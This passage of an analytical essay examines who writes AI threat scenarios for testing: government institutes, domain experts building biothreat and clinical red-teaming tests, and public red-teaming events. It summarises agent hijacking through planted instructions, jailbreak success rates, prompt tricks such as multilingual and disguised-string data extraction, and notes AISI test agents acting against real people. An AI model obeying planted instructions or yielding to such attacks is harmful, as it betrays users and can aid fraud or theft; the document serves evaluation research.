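Governments have their own priorities. In February 2025 the British government renamed AISI from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Ministers also created a team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse. They said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, because it should build evidence about the most serious risks to help the government protect the public.

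The change shows how much a list can depend on who writes it. The British government added fraud, which is missing from Bengio and colleagues' table of the labs' frameworks, and removed bias, which has no agreed rule for judging it. A government may be wise to avoid scoring such harms, since it would have to rule on which opinions are acceptable, but people harmed by a biased model might disagree with the omission.

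By contrast, the US government tested models for political content. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to research and publish evaluations of frontier models from China, and to assess foreign influence, the adoption of foreign models and the state of international competition. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the first large result, from September 2025. CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some public and others built by CAISI with universities and federal agencies.

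Several of the findings would be useful to any business choosing a model. CAISI tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions that draw an AI agent away from the user's task. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on the American frontier models. In the simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details, so the small bank would want to know this before letting such an agent handle its invoices. When testers used a common jailbreak technique, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

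CAISI also counted how often the models repeated what it considered inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. The DeepSeek models did so four times as often as the American ones on a dataset of what CAISI called "politically sensitive questions", as quoted in Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). The absolute rates were fairly low. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek V3.1 matched misleading party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones.

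CAISI repeated the exercise with more questions on a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* gives each model a "CCP alignment score", the average percentage of party talking points that it agrees with when answering a question. Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, and it scored very low in Spanish and Arabic. A tester who asked only in English would have considered the model almost uncensored. The model and the scoring method stayed the same, so this is unusually clean evidence that the language of a scenario matters.

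NIST explains that censorship and weak security in these models may put developers, consumers and US national security at risk, and that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. Those are legitimate reasons for a government to investigate. CAISI also ran the same tests on American models, which made the comparison fairer. But the score counts only one government's talking points, so a model that repeated Washington's or Moscow's would do well on it. The evaluation also covered price, which has little to do with safety, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". Even readers who trust the figures on hijacking can therefore suspect that trade policy influenced what CAISI chose to measure.

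AISI has also compared leading models, but on a narrower question. It found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which anyone can download, had about the same cyber ability as closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) argue in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI is well placed to act as an honest broker in this sort of work because it belongs to neither AI superpower.

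### The public's view of public testing

A public mandate is worth more if the public can see how the institute uses it. In June 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) described reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on leading models' capabilities. By August, Congress was asking why the reports had stopped. That month, the White House also finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but did not publish it, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). The administration later declined to give key documents about the framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite a September agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

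Information hazards are hardly a reason to withhold the general rules for testing. If anything, the government has less excuse for withholding them than the labs would, since the labs publish long system cards even though they aren't accountable to voters.

Who controls CAISI also matters. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report citing two former officials, says the White House had recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think closeness to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money. Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of the British institute's, and it has had no permanent leader since its last director resigned after a few months. Neither side has shown that anyone has changed a finding.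 Still, a body in this position offers weaker protection against political pressure than against commercial pressure, which was the problem it was supposed to solve.

### Access, time and missing harms

Critics of government testing usually object that it depends on the labs' consent. AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. In September 2026 its access also depended on another government, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that the official reason was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies". *OpenAI and Anthropic could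 withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI.

The administration dropped its request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). By Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count, the British had been without early access for 17 days. A frontier model can go from finished to released in not much longer than that.

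An institute that can lose access to models also has a reason to avoid scenarios the labs would resent. There is no sign that AISI has done this, and the GPT-5.5 result, which embarrassed OpenAI, suggests it has not. Still, there would be no record of an avoided scenario if nobody had proposed it. A law requiring labs to submit their models would remove this incentive, though Britain could not easily enforce it on an American company willing to delay its British launch. The US government also relies on requests. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes a June 2026 order that asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess a model before release.

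Thirty days is enough for skilled people to find a great deal, since the AI Security Institute (AISI) broke GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours. It is much less adequate for writing new scenarios, because a realistic cyber range or a set of 600 chemistry questions can't be put together in the weeks before a launch. The institutes therefore build their tests in advance and reuse them, but the tests become outdated quickly. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from the eight months it had estimated the previous November. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Incidents can also halt testing. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after its own test agents acted against real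 people.

Short testing windows therefore limit the choice of scenario more than they limit the attack. An institute with early access to unfinished models, or with a permanent place inside the lab, would have time to notice a new ability and write a scenario around it. An institute that receives the model a few weeks before launch will mostly run scenarios it already has.

Critics also worry that a focus on national security leads the institutes to neglect other harms. The institutes can reply that they are small and should do what others can't. A consumer regulator can investigate a bank's chatbot that misleads customers about overdrafts, but it can't test whether a model can hack a power station. AISI's remit also includes public safety, and its researchers have gone beyond narrow security topics by running large experiments on how AI models persuade people.

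This reply is reasonable as long as someone else tests for the remaining harms before release and readers know which harms the government tested for. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 describes government tests only in biology and cybersecurity. A customer who hears that two governments tested the model might well assume they checked whether it gives honest financial advice.

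## The case for domain experts

A fraud investigator might see at once that the bank example tests the wrong thing. Suppose clerks stop most invoice fraud by calling the supplier on the old phone number before changing any account details. A model that writes flawless emails would then add little to the danger, and it would be more useful to test whether the model can help the fraudster get past the phone call. Someone who had never worked on such a case would probably test the email, because it is the most familiar part of the fraud.

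The case for domain experts is that every field has steps like the phone call, and only people who have done the work know which they are. CDT and Data & Society, two American nonprofits that study technology and society, made a similar argument to the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. The danger of misuse depends on what attackers want and already have, as well as on what the model can do, so the two groups wanted labs to consult domain experts, partly to check that each test measures a real risk.

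Biology shows why that check matters. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that several models had outperformed human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, with the best scoring 45.1% against the experts' 38.4%. But Epoch AI, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, argues that while a low score on a biology benchmark suggests that the model adds little risk, a high score is "highly ambiguous" because it may not predict whether the model could help an amateur make a weapon. Frontier models now score highly on many of these tests, so the results are usually ambiguous.

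### From an attack to 1,010 prompts

The Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework is an unusually well-documented attempt to turn expert knowledge into tests. Two private companies, Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design Group, built it, and so far it covers only bacteria. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) criticizes earlier benchmarks on three grounds. First, a long list of unrelated questions can hide the danger, because a model might fail three-quarters of them while the quarter it answers might provide fairly complete instructions for one task. Second, earlier benchmarks concentrate on sophisticated attackers, although unskilled ones are more likely to try and have more to gain from a model's help. Third, they cover only biology, although an attacker also has to choose a target and avoid arrest.

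Ackerman and colleagues therefore outlined a biological attack first and then derived their questions from it. Ten biosecurity experts corrected the draft outline. The experts' current and former employers included the FBI's directorate for weapons of mass destruction, the US National Intelligence Council and a British institute of microbiology. The finished outline has nine categories, from deciding to seek a biological weapon to avoiding detection, and 27 smaller elements.

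The same ten experts then listed 117 tasks an attacker would need to complete. They marked each one as essential or helpful, and as technical, operational or a mixture, and estimated how much an AI model could help with it. These labels record what the experts know about bottlenecks. An outsider might find two tasks equally alarming even if the attack depends on only one of them.

Next, fifteen people wrote the questions that an attacker might ask while working on each task. Seven were experts. The team recruited the other eight, graduate students or people of similar ability with little or no training in biology, to ask what an untrained attacker would ask. Every task went to at least three writers, including at least one expert, and the tasks where AI might help most went to five.

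The writers produced 2,991 questions, and the researchers kept 1,361. The researchers dropped questions that made no sense or that anyone could answer without AI, merged duplicates, and set aside questions about terrorism in general, such as how to communicate covertly, for other tests. Of the remaining questions, 367 (27%) concern the decision to use a biological weapon, the choice of target or the need for secrecy. OpenAI's four standard tests for novices cover only laboratory know-how and none of these topics.

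A question still has to become a prompt that a tester can give to a model. In the second paper of the series, *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*, Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025) describe collecting more than 7,000 candidate prompts from an online writing exercise, red-teaming and existing benchmarks. They removed duplicates and poor-quality prompts, tested each candidate for uplift, and kept the 1,010 that ordinary search tools could not easily answer. An amateur might well have kept a frightening prompt that a quick search could answer.

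In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) tested the prompts on one openly available model and had fifteen experts grade 942 answers. The graders included microbiologists, biodefence specialists and people who knew how terrorists and states run covert operations. They scored each answer on criteria including accuracy, completeness and the hazard it would pose if published, and the team set a cautious and a lenient threshold for concern.

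| What an answer had to be | Share over the cautious threshold | Share over the lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 87.7% | 62.8% |
| Accurate, complete and hazardous | 10.0% | 1.0% |

An exam marked only for correctness would have made this model look very dangerous. The experts considered more than correctness, and their judgement led the team to rate the risk as relatively low. This is good evidence that the success criterion matters. It is weaker evidence that only experts could have applied it, because no non-experts graded the same answers. The team also chose its own thresholds and tested only one model, which it did not name.

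Expertise also affected the choice of pathogen. Many benchmarks use a harmless stand-in to avoid spreading dangerous information. Ackerman and colleagues object that public information about a pathogen with a military history differs from that about an ordinary laboratory bacterium. A model trained on this information may therefore perform better or worse on the pathogen than on the stand-in, and a test on the stand-in would not show which.

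Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote the 542 prompts in *BioTIER* (2026), including 144 that a model should answer, so that the test also detects models that refuse too much. Every prompt had to pass three rounds of review and receive consensus approval. Fourteen experts wrote the 107 tasks in *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), including 46 fictional high-risk scenarios where the hazard is hidden in attached data and the model can find it only by analysing the files. A writer without training in biology could hardly have built such a scenario.

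### Clinicians and their own cases

In medicine, the expert who writes the scenario is often the person who would use the model, and harm can occur without an attacker. Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues ran a workshop at a conference in August 2024 for 46 people, 18 of them with a clinical background (*Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare*, 2025). They divided the participants into twelve groups, each with at least one clinical expert, and gave them about two hours with four models. They told participants to behave like well-meaning staff trying to help a patient.

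The clinicians chose the cases. In each group, one clinician described an ordinary working routine, and the group wrote prompts for the places where a model might fit in. The groups reported 32 prompts that produced potentially harmful answers. One prompt told GPT-4o to act as a joint replacement surgeon and described a 79-year-old woman with knee pain. The model recommended a knee replacement, although her symptoms suggested sciatica or an inflamed bursa, neither of which is a good reason for the operation. In another case, a participant uploaded the same X-ray of a curved spine twice, once labelled "preop" and once "postop", and the model described how much straighter the spine had become.

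A layperson could have thought of the X-ray trick, but the knee case required someone who knew that the pain running down the back of the leg mattered more than the pain in the knee. A tester without that knowledge would probably have found nothing wrong with the model's answer.

The workshop can't show how often models make such mistakes, because participants recorded only the failures. Many clinical specialties were unrepresented. When the organisers retried the prompts two to four months later, many of the failures did not recur, sometimes even on the model that had produced them. Balazadeh and colleagues conclude that the categories of failure, such as fixating on a misleading detail, will stay useful longer than the prompts.

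*Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (2025) describes a larger exercise that Chang, Farah and colleagues ran at Stanford with 80 participants. Every group had at least one physician and one computer scientist or engineer. Participants with clinical backgrounds based their prompts on past patients and hypothetical cases. The organisers supplied invented medical notes for anyone who wanted them, and forbade prompts that no one would use in real care, such as telling the model that it is a racist doctor.

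The groups wrote 376 prompts, which the researchers ran on four versions of ChatGPT. Reviewers judged 20.1% of the 1,504 answers inappropriate, and about half of those contained invented or inaccurate information. Newer versions did better overall, but 81 prompts that got an acceptable answer from the oldest version got an inappropriate one from at least one newer version. All these models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

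The exercise also revealed a pattern that a list of forbidden questions would have missed. The model said no when participants asked whether it was acceptable to leave a patient's medical details in a public place, but when a participant posing as a physician asked for a letter telling a patient that he had brain cancer, to be left in the lobby of the man's workplace, the model wrote it. Chang and colleagues observed that the medical participants brought realistic and ethically difficult situations, while the technical ones knew how to push a model to its limits. Each group contained both, so the results can't show how much either contributed.

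The clinicians also did not make all three of the scenario writer's decisions. The organisers chose four kinds of harm in advance (to safety, privacy, accuracy and fairness), and six medical students made the final rulings by the standard of what a clinician would recommend. Participants from different disciplines had disagreed about what counted as appropriate, so two students judged each answer and a third broke ties.

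More recent work gives clinicians a smaller role in writing the scenarios. In *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025), software agents carry out the red-teaming, and physicians review the results and judge the failures. This saves the physicians time but gives them less chance to propose cases from their own wards that the programmers had not thought of.

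### How far experts disagree

The advice to ask experts is useful only if it doesn't matter much which experts a lab asks. The largest recent test of this is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study in which 272 AI experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025. In a Delphi study, experts give judgements anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and then revise their own.

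The experts each listed the three risks that worried them most for the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first but appeared on only 26.8% of the lists, followed by power centralization at 23.5% and disinformation at 22.1%. Random picks would have put each risk on 12.5% of the lists, so the top concern appeared only about twice as often as chance would predict. The top five risks also had nearly equal severity ratings, all averaging between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale.

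The ranking also depended on what experts were asked. Overreliance on AI came eighth among their top concerns but twentieth for severity. This may be because experts rated severity only for risks within their own expertise but could name any risk as a concern.

The experts agreed much more about who should act. For most risks, they gave the main responsibility to the developers of general-purpose models, along with governments, regulators and standards bodies. Two of these experts could give a lab rather different lists of harms, even if both thought the lab should test for the harms they listed.

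Experts also disagree when given a specific scenario. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a panel that estimated how much AI would help criminals in a ransomware scenario. The panel's estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, varied far more than its estimates of probabilities. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while a damage estimate has no upper limit. Some of the variation was probably due to error. One expert apparently ignored the baseline and gave a figure three times lower, and another gave the same estimate for every benchmark task, regardless of difficulty.

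Such mistakes matter more when the panel is small. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), only seven experts rated every task, and the researchers had to remove data from two participants who had misread the question. Some participants also felt drawn to raise their estimates with each task because the tasks came in order of difficulty.

The writer of a biological scenario most needs to know which step holds an attacker back, but none of these studies measures how far biosecurity experts disagree about this. OpenAI and Anthropic both consult specialists yet test for different bottlenecks. That is only weak evidence that experts disagree, because the two labs are partly describing different attackers.

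In their pilot, Ackerman and colleagues discarded any score more than a quarter of the scale away from the median for that answer, which removed most of their direct evidence of disagreement. The medians moved by less than 2%. But an expert who rates an answer as far more hazardous than everyone else does may have misread the scale, or may be the only one who recognised the danger. Ackerman and colleagues mention a Delphi round as an alternative, which would have taken more time and money but would have let that expert explain the score.

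### Blind spots, employers and secrecy

Critics say that experts see their own field and miss what happens between fields. The biothreat project's method partly supports this criticism, because the team told its experts to start with the parts of an attack they knew best. The team also left out viruses, automated laboratories and AI tools for designing proteins, which it plans to cover later. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends broader panels that include biosecurity experts to judge what a benchmark score means in practice, people who know biological weapons to judge whether the scenario is realistic, and people who work in biodefence.

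Adding more specialists doesn't guarantee that they will combine their knowledge. The biothreat project's better answer was a role-play in which people of differing skill acted out a scenario as attackers, partly to find prompts that cut across the categories. A specialist who has to work through an attack from start to finish will run into parts outside their own field.

A second worry is that many experts work for the labs whose models they test. OpenAI, for example, convened the 25 specialists who advised on its newest biological scenarios. In *The PPOu Framework*, Goldstein and Sastry (2024) note that outside testers often have to sign nondisclosure agreements, and want research into whether the agreements stop testers from speaking up when a lab misdescribes their results. (Sastry worked at OpenAI.) Even Ackerman and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which frontier models gave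 a great deal of operational help, but say nondisclosure and security concerns prevent them from describing the work or naming who was behind it.

Goldstein and Sastry suggest that a third party could oversee the testing and arrange the experts' access. This would reduce the lab's influence over the experts but not eliminate it. A virologist who hopes for more of this work still has a reason to stay on good terms with the few companies that need it. Clinicians are less exposed to this pressure because hospitals pay their salaries.

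The most serious objection is that domain experts may fail to imagine new kinds of attack. A physician has seen patients harmed and a fraud investigator has seen money stolen, but as far as Ackerman and colleagues know, nobody who took part in their project has ever planned or carried out a biological attack, so the experts had to reason from past cases. The method reinforced this, because the team's hints to question writers often referred to earlier weapons programmes. The team also asked for tasks that would stay much the same for at least five years, which keeps the benchmark from going out of date but steers the experts away from any route that new technology might open.

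Cybersecurity has records of real breaches that experts can check their guesses against. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out that biology has no such database, so panels must reason about attacks that have not happened. The experts' sense of what is difficult may also be going out of date. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), people with limited bioscience training who used AI models performed at or above expert level on biology tasks done on a computer. A professor who remembers which steps her students failed at may therefore be describing a bottleneck that a model has since removed, at least for work that needs no laboratory.

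Ackerman and colleagues reply that their experts know the history of biological weapons better than most attackers would. That is probably true, and this knowledge is most useful for anticipating the unskilled attackers they consider most likely. It is less useful for anticipating an attacker who tries something new. They accept that this weakness may persist, so they recommend red-teaming alongside any benchmark. Including people from outside the field, as they did with the eight non-experts, also partly addresses it.

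Finally, few experts can see the details, which limits how much they can correct one another. Ackerman and colleagues share the ordered list of 117 tasks only with vetted users, because it might serve as a blueprint for an attack, and they withhold parts of the outline from the public version of their paper. They argue that other researchers can criticise their framework because it is set out explicitly, but this is true only for those with access. Everyone else can still check how many experts took part, their backgrounds, how the writers divided the work and why the team threw out more than half of the first questions. OpenAI has published much less about its own biological scenarios. Medicine seldom needs such secrecy, and Chang and colleagues put their prompts, the models' answers and the reviewers' comments online, where any doctor can dispute a ruling.

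## The case for the public

Chang and colleagues had medical students judge ChatGPT's answers by a clinician's standard, but the patient whose cancer diagnosis was to be left in a lobby might have used a different standard. He also has a better claim than any clinician to say how serious that disclosure would be, because it would happen to him.

The case for letting the public write threat scenarios also rests on what the public knows. A small professional team can't know every harm that arises in languages its members don't speak, jobs they have never done and places they have never lived. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 26 interviews with practitioners and participants and on observation of three public events. One interviewee, who wanted community college students to take part, said that every college has its own odd local problem,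 and gave the example of loggers who are also metalworkers on a deteriorating coast.

Singh and colleagues also describe a harm that involved no attacker. When Jake Moffatt booked flights with Air Canada after his grandmother died, the airline's chatbot wrongly suggested he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. A Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. A scenario writer who starts from a list of attackers would miss this case, but many of the airline's passengers could have imagined it.

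Singh and colleagues use cases like this to develop the idea of a "reasonable expectation of safety". It involves asking whether the person expected to be safe, for example because they were using the system as its rules allow, and whether the public would recognise that expectation as reasonable. They argue that institutions can't answer these questions alone, and that people's experiences of harm should count as evidence early in a system's development, as well as in court afterwards.

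*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) cites earlier research in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversation as more harmful than outsiders did. This doesn't prove the members were right. But stereotypes are among the dissentive risks, which people have no agreed rule for judging, so a lab that asks only outsiders will probably report less harm from the same model than one that also asks members.

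### Public attack and public agenda

The term "public red-teaming" covers two activities. In a public attack, the organisers write the threat scenarios and invite a crowd to try them. In a public agenda, the crowd decides what the scenarios should be about. If the small bank invited its customers to trick its chatbot into revealing an account number, it would be holding a public attack. If it asked them what they feared the chatbot might do, they would be setting the agenda, and some might mention bad advice about overdrafts.

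The arguments that the public bears the harms and knows about them mainly support letting the public choose which harms to test for. A customer who knows of an unlisted harm can't report it by testing a model for the listed ones. Yet in the best-known public exercises, participants have mostly attacked models.

| Exercise | Who took part | Who chose the harms | What participants could decide |
|---|---|---|---|
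| DEF CON, August 2023 | 2,244 people | The organisers, with AI companies, the White House and civil society groups | Which of 21 set challenges to try |
| DEF CON, August 2024 | 495 hackers | The participants, subject to a panel from the model's developer | Which flaws to look for |
| NIST's ARIA pilot, autumn 2024 | 457 people enrolled | The ARIA programme | How to attack three set scenarios |
| CAMLIS conference, October 2024 | A team drawn from the ARIA pilot's 30 top scorers | The organisers, using six categories from a published list of risks | How to attack, and what they thought of the categories |
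| Singapore, late 2024 | 54 experts in person, 308 people online | The government chose bias, and the 54 experts voted on which kinds | Kinds of bias and individual cases |
| Singapore, January 2026 | More than 80 experts | The organisers | How to attack seven set challenges |

The largest attack competitions also set their targets in advance. In a competition that AISI held with the company Gray Swan (2025), participants made 1.8 million attempts to produce 44 specified behaviours.

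### Twenty-one challenges in Las Vegas

The 2023 event at DEF CON, the hacker conference, was the largest of the six exercises in the table. The nonprofit Humane Intelligence led the design of the challenges in what it called an equal partnership with the AI companies, the White House and civil society groups, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. The labs therefore helped write the test for their own models. Each participant had 50 minutes. The organisers also decided how many points each harm earned. KQED reported 20 points for a false claim about a historical political figure and 50 for bias against a particular group.

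The organisers' presentation, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, gives the wording of all 21 challenges. Five of them asked for false information that a judge could check on Wikipedia. A participant who caught a model giving wrong advice about her own town's eviction rules might therefore have scored nothing, even though such local knowledge is a reason to invite the public. Only one challenge was about languages other than English, and it accounted for 414 of the 17,469 conversations. Another accepted any harmful response, but only if participants got it with a technique that wasn't on the organisers' handout.

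ITPro Today reported that judges accepted 76% of the submissions for faulty mathematics, 61% of those for invented geography and 45% of those for false legal information. These harms were all on the list already, but the hackers' methods were more interesting. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces the summary of the organisers' final report, which describes how hackers got false answers by speaking with authority or by telling the model about themselves. Ordinary users do the same, so they may unintentionally steer a model towards the answer they want to hear. This suggests that a crowd can reveal how a harm happens even when it has no say over the list.

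### A bounty for anything the developer had missed

The 2024 event gave participants much more freedom. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-ended bounty on OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. Participants looked for flaws missing from the model card, the developer's description of what the model does well and badly. A panel from OLMo's safety programme decided which reports justified a change to the documentation and a cash payment.

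CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* is by the winner of the prize for best single submission, who noticed that OLMo's model card didn't say whether the model was suitable for legal advice. The winner asked OLMo to summarise laws that don't exist, such as a Nevada bill on "AI Sanitation", and it made up a bill number and a purpose. The judges wanted twenty different prompts as evidence, and the developer then added a warning to the card that the model may accidentally give professional advice.

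A participant clearly found a harm that the developer's professionals had left out, but this is a weaker example of lay knowledge, because the winner had a professional interest in AI risk and concluded that testing legal advice properly would take a panel of lawyers. Some people also already knew of the harm, since false legal information had been among the 21 challenges a year earlier.

The success criterion also limited the participants' freedom. The winner had earned a first bounty with an attack that switched between English, Japanese and Korean. On the second day the organisers required submissions in English, because the judges struggled to grade foreign-language samples. This was practical, but it excluded harms that the judges couldn't read.

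### Film spoilers and office software

Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, complain that red-teaming inside companies favours the developers' own classifications of harm over those users might come up with. Several of them work for Humane Intelligence, which organised the exercises they describe. One exercise, open to any adult living in the United States, was part of a pilot of NIST's Assessing the Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme.

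The ARIA programme defined the three scenarios. Participants had to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, a travel adviser make factual errors or plan nonsensical trips, and a film and television guide reveal spoilers. Few of the 457 people who enrolled would probably have listed spoilers among the harms they feared.

The best scorers could then join a second exercise at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and security, where they attacked office software that four companies or other owners had submitted. The organisers also asked them to assess how useful the six risk categories were for red-teaming, so participants could criticise the list, but only after someone else had written it. Kennedy and colleagues describe the design of both exercises but not what participants found, so their paper can't show whether participants discovered anything the professionals had missed.

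They argue that such exercises help civil society keep its "agenda-setting power" over AI. In these two cases, however, the organisers and the public bodies working with them set the agenda. That may be better than leaving it to a lab, but it supports having government institutes write the scenarios rather than the public.

### What Singapore's participants added

Singapore's 2024 exercise came closest to letting the public set the agenda. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, worked with Humane Intelligence and institutes in nine Asian countries, according to its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025). IMDA chose the general subject, cultural bias. Before the event, participants from each country gave examples of bias in nine categories and voted on which categories mattered most in their country. IMDA based this discussion on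 a benchmark of biases relevant to English speakers in the United States.

The Indian participants put caste first, which was on neither the American benchmark nor IMDA's list. The Vietnamese reported that age bias in their country is often against the young, because people respect the old more. The South Koreans added physical appearance, which was less of a discovery because the benchmark already covered it and IMDA had left it off the list it gave participants. IMDA created a separate group of challenges for these additions and other country-specific biases, and that group produced 9.5% of the successful attempts in the in-person exercise.

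Participants wrote as ordinary users with no wish to cause harm. Even so, 86.1% of their successful attempts needed only one message. Flattering questions, such as which South Korean province has the prettiest people, worked particularly well. A tester looking for hostile stereotypes might not have thought to ask them.

The 54 people who voted were specialists in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies, chosen through the partner institutes. They drew on their own experience as well as their training, so the vote falls between an expert consultation and a public agenda. The 308 people who took part online in December had no vote, although they could submit examples in an open category. Neither group could have changed the topic from bias to another, such as fraud.

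IMDA did not repeat the vote in 2026. Its *Challenge Report* (2026) describes seven set challenges in which invited experts from 14 countries tried to extract hidden data from simulated apps, first in English and then in a regional language. Attacks that disguised words as unusual strings of characters succeeded 52.5% of the time in the regional languages and 21.6% in English. Attacks that relied on social or cultural norms succeeded less often in the regional languages (26.3%) than in English (37.6%).

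IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports that one participant needed more than an hour and 58 techniques to get the data out of an app in English. In Khmer, the same app revealed it at once when the participant asked whether it knew any special words. This is only one person's result, but it shows why a lab that tests in English needs help from Khmer speakers. They can give that help as attackers without having any say over the list, whereas adding caste to the list took a different kind of contribution.

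### Comparing fears with tests

If labs knew which harms people fear most, they could compare them with the harms in their system cards. At DEF CON in 2023, participants were competing for points and for graphics cards worth $4,500 each, so they probably chose challenges that looked easy or fun rather than the harms they feared most. They had 2,350 conversations about extracting a hidden credit card number and only 191 about models that treat majority and minority groups inconsistently.

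The Singapore vote is more informative because IMDA asked participants which kinds of bias were of greatest concern in their countries. Gender, geography and socio-economic status were each priorities in at least half of the nine countries. The labs' safety frameworks focus mainly on other risks. A lab may still test for these biases, but its framework gives it little reason to include one such as caste bias.

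The vote can't show that the Indian participants feared caste bias more than cyberattacks, because cyberattacks weren't an option. To show that, a survey would have to list weapons, fraud, bias and bad advice together, let people add other harms, and use a representative sample. The 24 risks in Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study could be a starting list.

People's fears are also an imperfect guide to danger. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) argues that red-teaming already concentrates on harms that are easy to measure, matter for compliance or have caused a public controversy. People are likely to name harms they have seen in the news, so a survey could push labs further towards the controversial ones. Asking people what has happened to them or someone they know, as well as what they fear, would reduce this problem.

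### Catastrophes and secrets

Few lay people can assess a rare, catastrophic threat. A bank customer doesn't know which step in growing a pathogen would stop a novice, and may never have thought about pathogens. Beginners can struggle even with easier subjects. A participant at an event in the Greenwood district of Tulsa, Oklahoma, told Singh and colleagues that most people in the room were at "level zero to level one", and compared the experience to giving caviar to a baby.

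This is a good reason not to let the public write a biological scenario, but a much weaker reason to exclude people from choosing which harms go on the list, since legislators outlaw crimes they wouldn't know how to commit. Another of Singh and colleagues' interviewees, who had helped organise a public event, thought that people don't care about the details of how AI is designed and "just want to be protected". People can say what they want protection from, but a public list could easily omit a threat that few of them have heard of. It therefore makes more sense to let the public add harms to the experts' list than to let it remove them.

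Secrecy raises a similar problem. No lab could safely tell 2,244 strangers which pathogen an attacker would use and what steps the attacker would take. Computer security partly solves this with coordinated disclosure, where whoever finds a flaw tells the system's owner and allows time to fix it before publishing. That works for a broken filter, but a published route to a biological weapon stays dangerous even after the lab fixes its model.

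Members of the public need far less secret information to choose which risks to test than to write the attacks. Singapore's participants added caste to the list of topics to test without learning anything dangerous. If the public asked for more tests on chemical weapons, a lab could likewise agree and keep the resulting scenario secret.

### Who attends and what happens afterwards

People who attend hacker conferences are not a cross-section of the public. The organisers of the 2023 event tried to correct for this by bringing 220 community college students and others from 18 states, and more than 60 Black and Brown residents of Greenwood also came. First place still went to a Stanford computer science student who specialised in AI. In Singapore, the 54 experts averaged six per country, and IMDA acknowledges that so few people may not represent each country's cultures and languages.

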